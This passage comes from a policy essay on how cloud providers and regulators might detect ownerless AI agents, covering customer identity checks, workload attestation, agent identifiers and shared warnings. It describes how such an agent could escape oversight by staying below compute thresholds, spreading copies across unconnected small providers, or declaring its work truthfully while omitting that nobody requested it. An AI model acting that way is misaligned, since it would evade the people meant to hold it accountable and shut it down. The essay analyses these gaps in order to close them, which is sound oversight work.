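Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a more selective approach in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Under their scheme, the US government would set a threshold of computing power, and providers would verify the identity of customers above it, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed so that it applied only to developers of the most advanced models. Egan and Heim argue that this is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's use or cut off access at any time, whereas an exporter can't easily take back a chip.

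The scheme would identify the customers that providers already know best, since anyone who rents tens of thousands of chips has normally negotiated a contract with salespeople. It would still be useful because a company can hide who controls it. But a small agent would fall far below any threshold of this kind, and lowering the threshold to eight chips would bring in a great many universities, start-ups and hobbyists, which Egan and Heim wanted to avoid.

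The scheme that Heim and colleagues outlined in 2024 would add information about a workload's purpose. The customer declares what the work is, and the provider compares the declaration with power, network and chip measurements. The scheme is meant for the same very large customers. Even if a provider extended it to customers using eight GPUs, an agent could truthfully declare that it was running a language model, and the measurements would match. The comparison would catch a customer who claimed to be running a chatbot while training a model, but not one who described the computation truthfully and left out that nobody had asked for it.

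### Proof from the chip

Confidential computing lets a customer ask the processor for proof about the provider's machine. Some researchers want to reverse this, so that the hardware gives the provider or a regulator proof about the customer's work while the data stays secret. In a simplified version, it would go like this:

1. The customer and the regulator agree on a property to check, such as "this job used fewer than 10^24 operations".
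2. A small checking program runs beside the customer's job in a protected part of the machine.
3. The program counts the operations and produces one result, yes or no.
4. The hardware signs the result, along with a measurement that shows which checking program produced it.
5. The provider verifies the signature. It learns the answer but not the model or the data.

A proof from a checking program would be much better than guessing from power readings, because the customer couldn't easily fake it. However, verifying claims about workloads this way is still an open problem, and any bug in the program would undermine the proof. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a partial alternative for large training runs. The chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and inspectors could later ask the developer to show which training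 run had produced them.

Attestation can show providers part of a workload's purpose. It can apply wherever a rule and suitable hardware exist, so in principle it could cover a single GPU server. It would miss an agent that runs on an ordinary small server and buys its answers from a model company. A proof about a program doesn't identify who is responsible for it unless the proof includes a registered owner's signature.

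The closest current legislation, the Chip Security Act, is narrower. It would require a way of verifying where advanced AI chips are, to stop smugglers from diverting them, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which still had to pass. Location checks would inform the government and the chip makers, but cloud providers already know where their own servers are.

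### Identifiers for agents

Alan Chan and colleagues address ownership most directly in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They propose giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information that others can look up. One reason is that when a system malfunctions, it may not be clear whom to contact to shut it down, and an identifier could point to that person.

Agent identifiers would be no harder to apply to a $10 server than to a cluster, but somebody has to ask for them. A website, payment company or model company could ask when an agent contacts it. The cloud provider couldn't read an identifier inside an encrypted message, so it would have to ask the customer to register agents with the account.

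An honest developer would comply with a requirement to give agents identifiers, while an unowned agent would probably have no identifier or an out-of-date one. A missing identifier is informative only if nearly all lawful agents have one. In the earlier example, a million accounts include 20,000 with lawful agents and ten with ownerless ones. Suppose the provider could somehow tell which accounts ran agents. If half of the lawful agents had identifiers, 10,010 accounts would lack one, and 1 in 1,001 of those would be ownerless. If 99% had them, only 210 accounts would lack one, 1 in 21 of those would be ownerless, and a fraud team could telephone all 210 customers in a week or two.

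Identifiers would also need to expire. The certificates that prove a website's identity expire regularly, but most sites renew them automatically, and an agent could do the same. Renewal would therefore have to require an action from the responsible person, such as logging in with an identity that a bank or government has verified. The forgotten hotel-price agent's identifier would then expire at the next renewal date, but so would the identifier of a business whose only engineer was on holiday.

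### Passing warnings between providers

A provider that closes an account for fraud could warn other providers. The Department of Commerce's proposal encourages this. In deciding whether to exempt a provider from identification duties, the department would consider whether the provider had joined a consortium that shares and analyses data about malicious activity without exposing customers. The consortium would also share tools and expertise with smaller providers.

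Providers that compared card numbers by exchanging only a hash of each one could still expose the numbers. If an outsider knows the six digits that identify the bank, only nine digits remain to be guessed, because the last digit is a checksum. A computer can hash all billion possibilities in seconds and find the original number. Better cryptographic methods let two companies find the entries their lists have in common and learn nothing about the rest.

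Shared warnings would help with somebody like Parks, who kept opening accounts, and with PurpleUrchin, which spread its trials across providers. They wouldn't identify a customer whom no provider has flagged, such as an agent that operates quietly.

The table compares the laws and proposals. "Small agent" here means one that uses a single small server or eight GPUs.

| Measure | Missing fact it supplies | Where it starts | Would it reach a small agent? |
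|---|---|---|---|
| US identification proposal | Identity; owners of companies | Any account of a foreign customer | Yes, unless the account looks American or the provider is exempt |
| India's directions | Identity, owner and stated purpose | Any account | Yes, at sign-up |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Location of the parent company | About 750 H100 chips | No |
| Identity checks for large-scale computing | Identity | Frontier AI development | No |
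| Declarations compared with measurements | Purpose | Tens of thousands of chips | No |
| Proof from the chip | Part of the purpose | Any machine with suitable hardware, if a rule covers it | Perhaps on GPUs; not on a small server |
| Agent identifiers | Owner | Any agent | Yes, if others insist on them |
| Shared warnings | None; they pass on what one provider knows | An account that somebody has flagged | No, if it is quiet |

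### Privacy, cost and mistaken suspensions

The main objection to measures that would cover a small agent is that they have to apply to everybody. To find a handful of ownerless accounts, a provider would have to identify a million customers. Global Voices points out that India's directions apply to services that often exist to provide anonymity. A journalist or a dissident may have good reason to rent a server without leaving a name, and a five-year register of names and addresses is attractive to thieves and governments.

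Defenders can reply that an identity check is less intrusive than looking for suspicious behaviour, because it collects a few facts once instead of analysing everything a customer's machine does for as long as it runs. The US proposal also requires providers to protect the records, for example with encryption, and to keep out employees who don't need them. It may be better to store less, by having a bank or government service confirm that it has verified the customer and can find them again, without giving the provider the identity document. The provider would then know that a responsible person exists, which is what it needs here, but this wouldn't help people who are in danger from their own government.

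ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, objected to the US proposal because of its cost and the lack of evidence for it. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) notes that nearly a decade after the government declared an emergency over cyberattacks, there was little public information about how attackers used American clouds. This argument is stronger for ownerless agents, because there is no confirmed case of one. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act*, projects that the bill would cost companies more than $206 million in compliance and lost sales. That bill concerns export licences for advanced technology, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of checking customers' names.

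A rough calculation suggests that the checks themselves would be cheap. If an automated document check costs $2 and 2% of customers need 15 minutes of a $40-an-hour employee's time, checking a million accounts would cost $2.2 million, or $2.20 each. The bookseller pays $120 a year, so an annual check would cost less than 2% of that. A host with 2,000 customers would pay $4,400 for the checks, but it would also have to write the procedures, train staff and secure the records, and those costs don't shrink in proportion to the number of customers. Losing customers who dislike the form might cost more than any of this.

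Some honest customers would fail the check because their documents had expired or the email went to a former employee. If the provider closed their accounts at once, the bookseller's shop could disappear over a weekend. The US proposal allows milder steps, such as contacting the customer or restricting the account, and a provider can stop a machine without deleting its disk. In Europe, a host that suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms generally has to explain why, and the GDPR restricts important decisions about people that no human has reviewed. These safeguards make mistakes easier to reverse, but they take more staff time for each agent found.

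### Splitting up and moving away

Thresholds give customers a reason to stay below them. Splitting up the training of a large model to do so is inefficient, because scattered chips spend much of their time waiting for each other's data. The new US rule also adds together "linked data centers" that share work. But each copy of an agent can work alone, so a large population of agents might run entirely on small accounts at unconnected companies, and no provider's total would look unusual.

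Checks without a threshold avoid this problem, because every account must be tied to a named person. Providers could then compare records, and one person responsible for 400 accounts at 40 companies would stand out. This would require a shared register of who rents from whom, nearly all of it about people who have done nothing wrong. Such a register would be hard to reconcile with European data-protection law, even with clever cryptography.

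Strict rules in one country can also move business to another. After India issued its directions, VPN companies including ExpressVPN and NordVPN removed their servers from the country but kept serving Indian customers from abroad. Other customers could turn to sellers such as Conway Cloud.

The reply is strongest for advanced chips. Most of them depend on American technology, so US export rules can apply to them even in foreign data centres, and a seller that refuses to check its customers may struggle to buy more. Other governments are gathering their own information. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Small servers don't need special chips, so governments have no comparable way to put pressure on the companies that rent them out.

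Displacement might make flags from the earlier test more likely to be correct. If ten ownerless agents moved from a provider with a million customers to a seller with 10,000, they would be a hundred times as common among its accounts. About one in 54 flags would then be correct, though someone would still have to persuade the seller to run the test.
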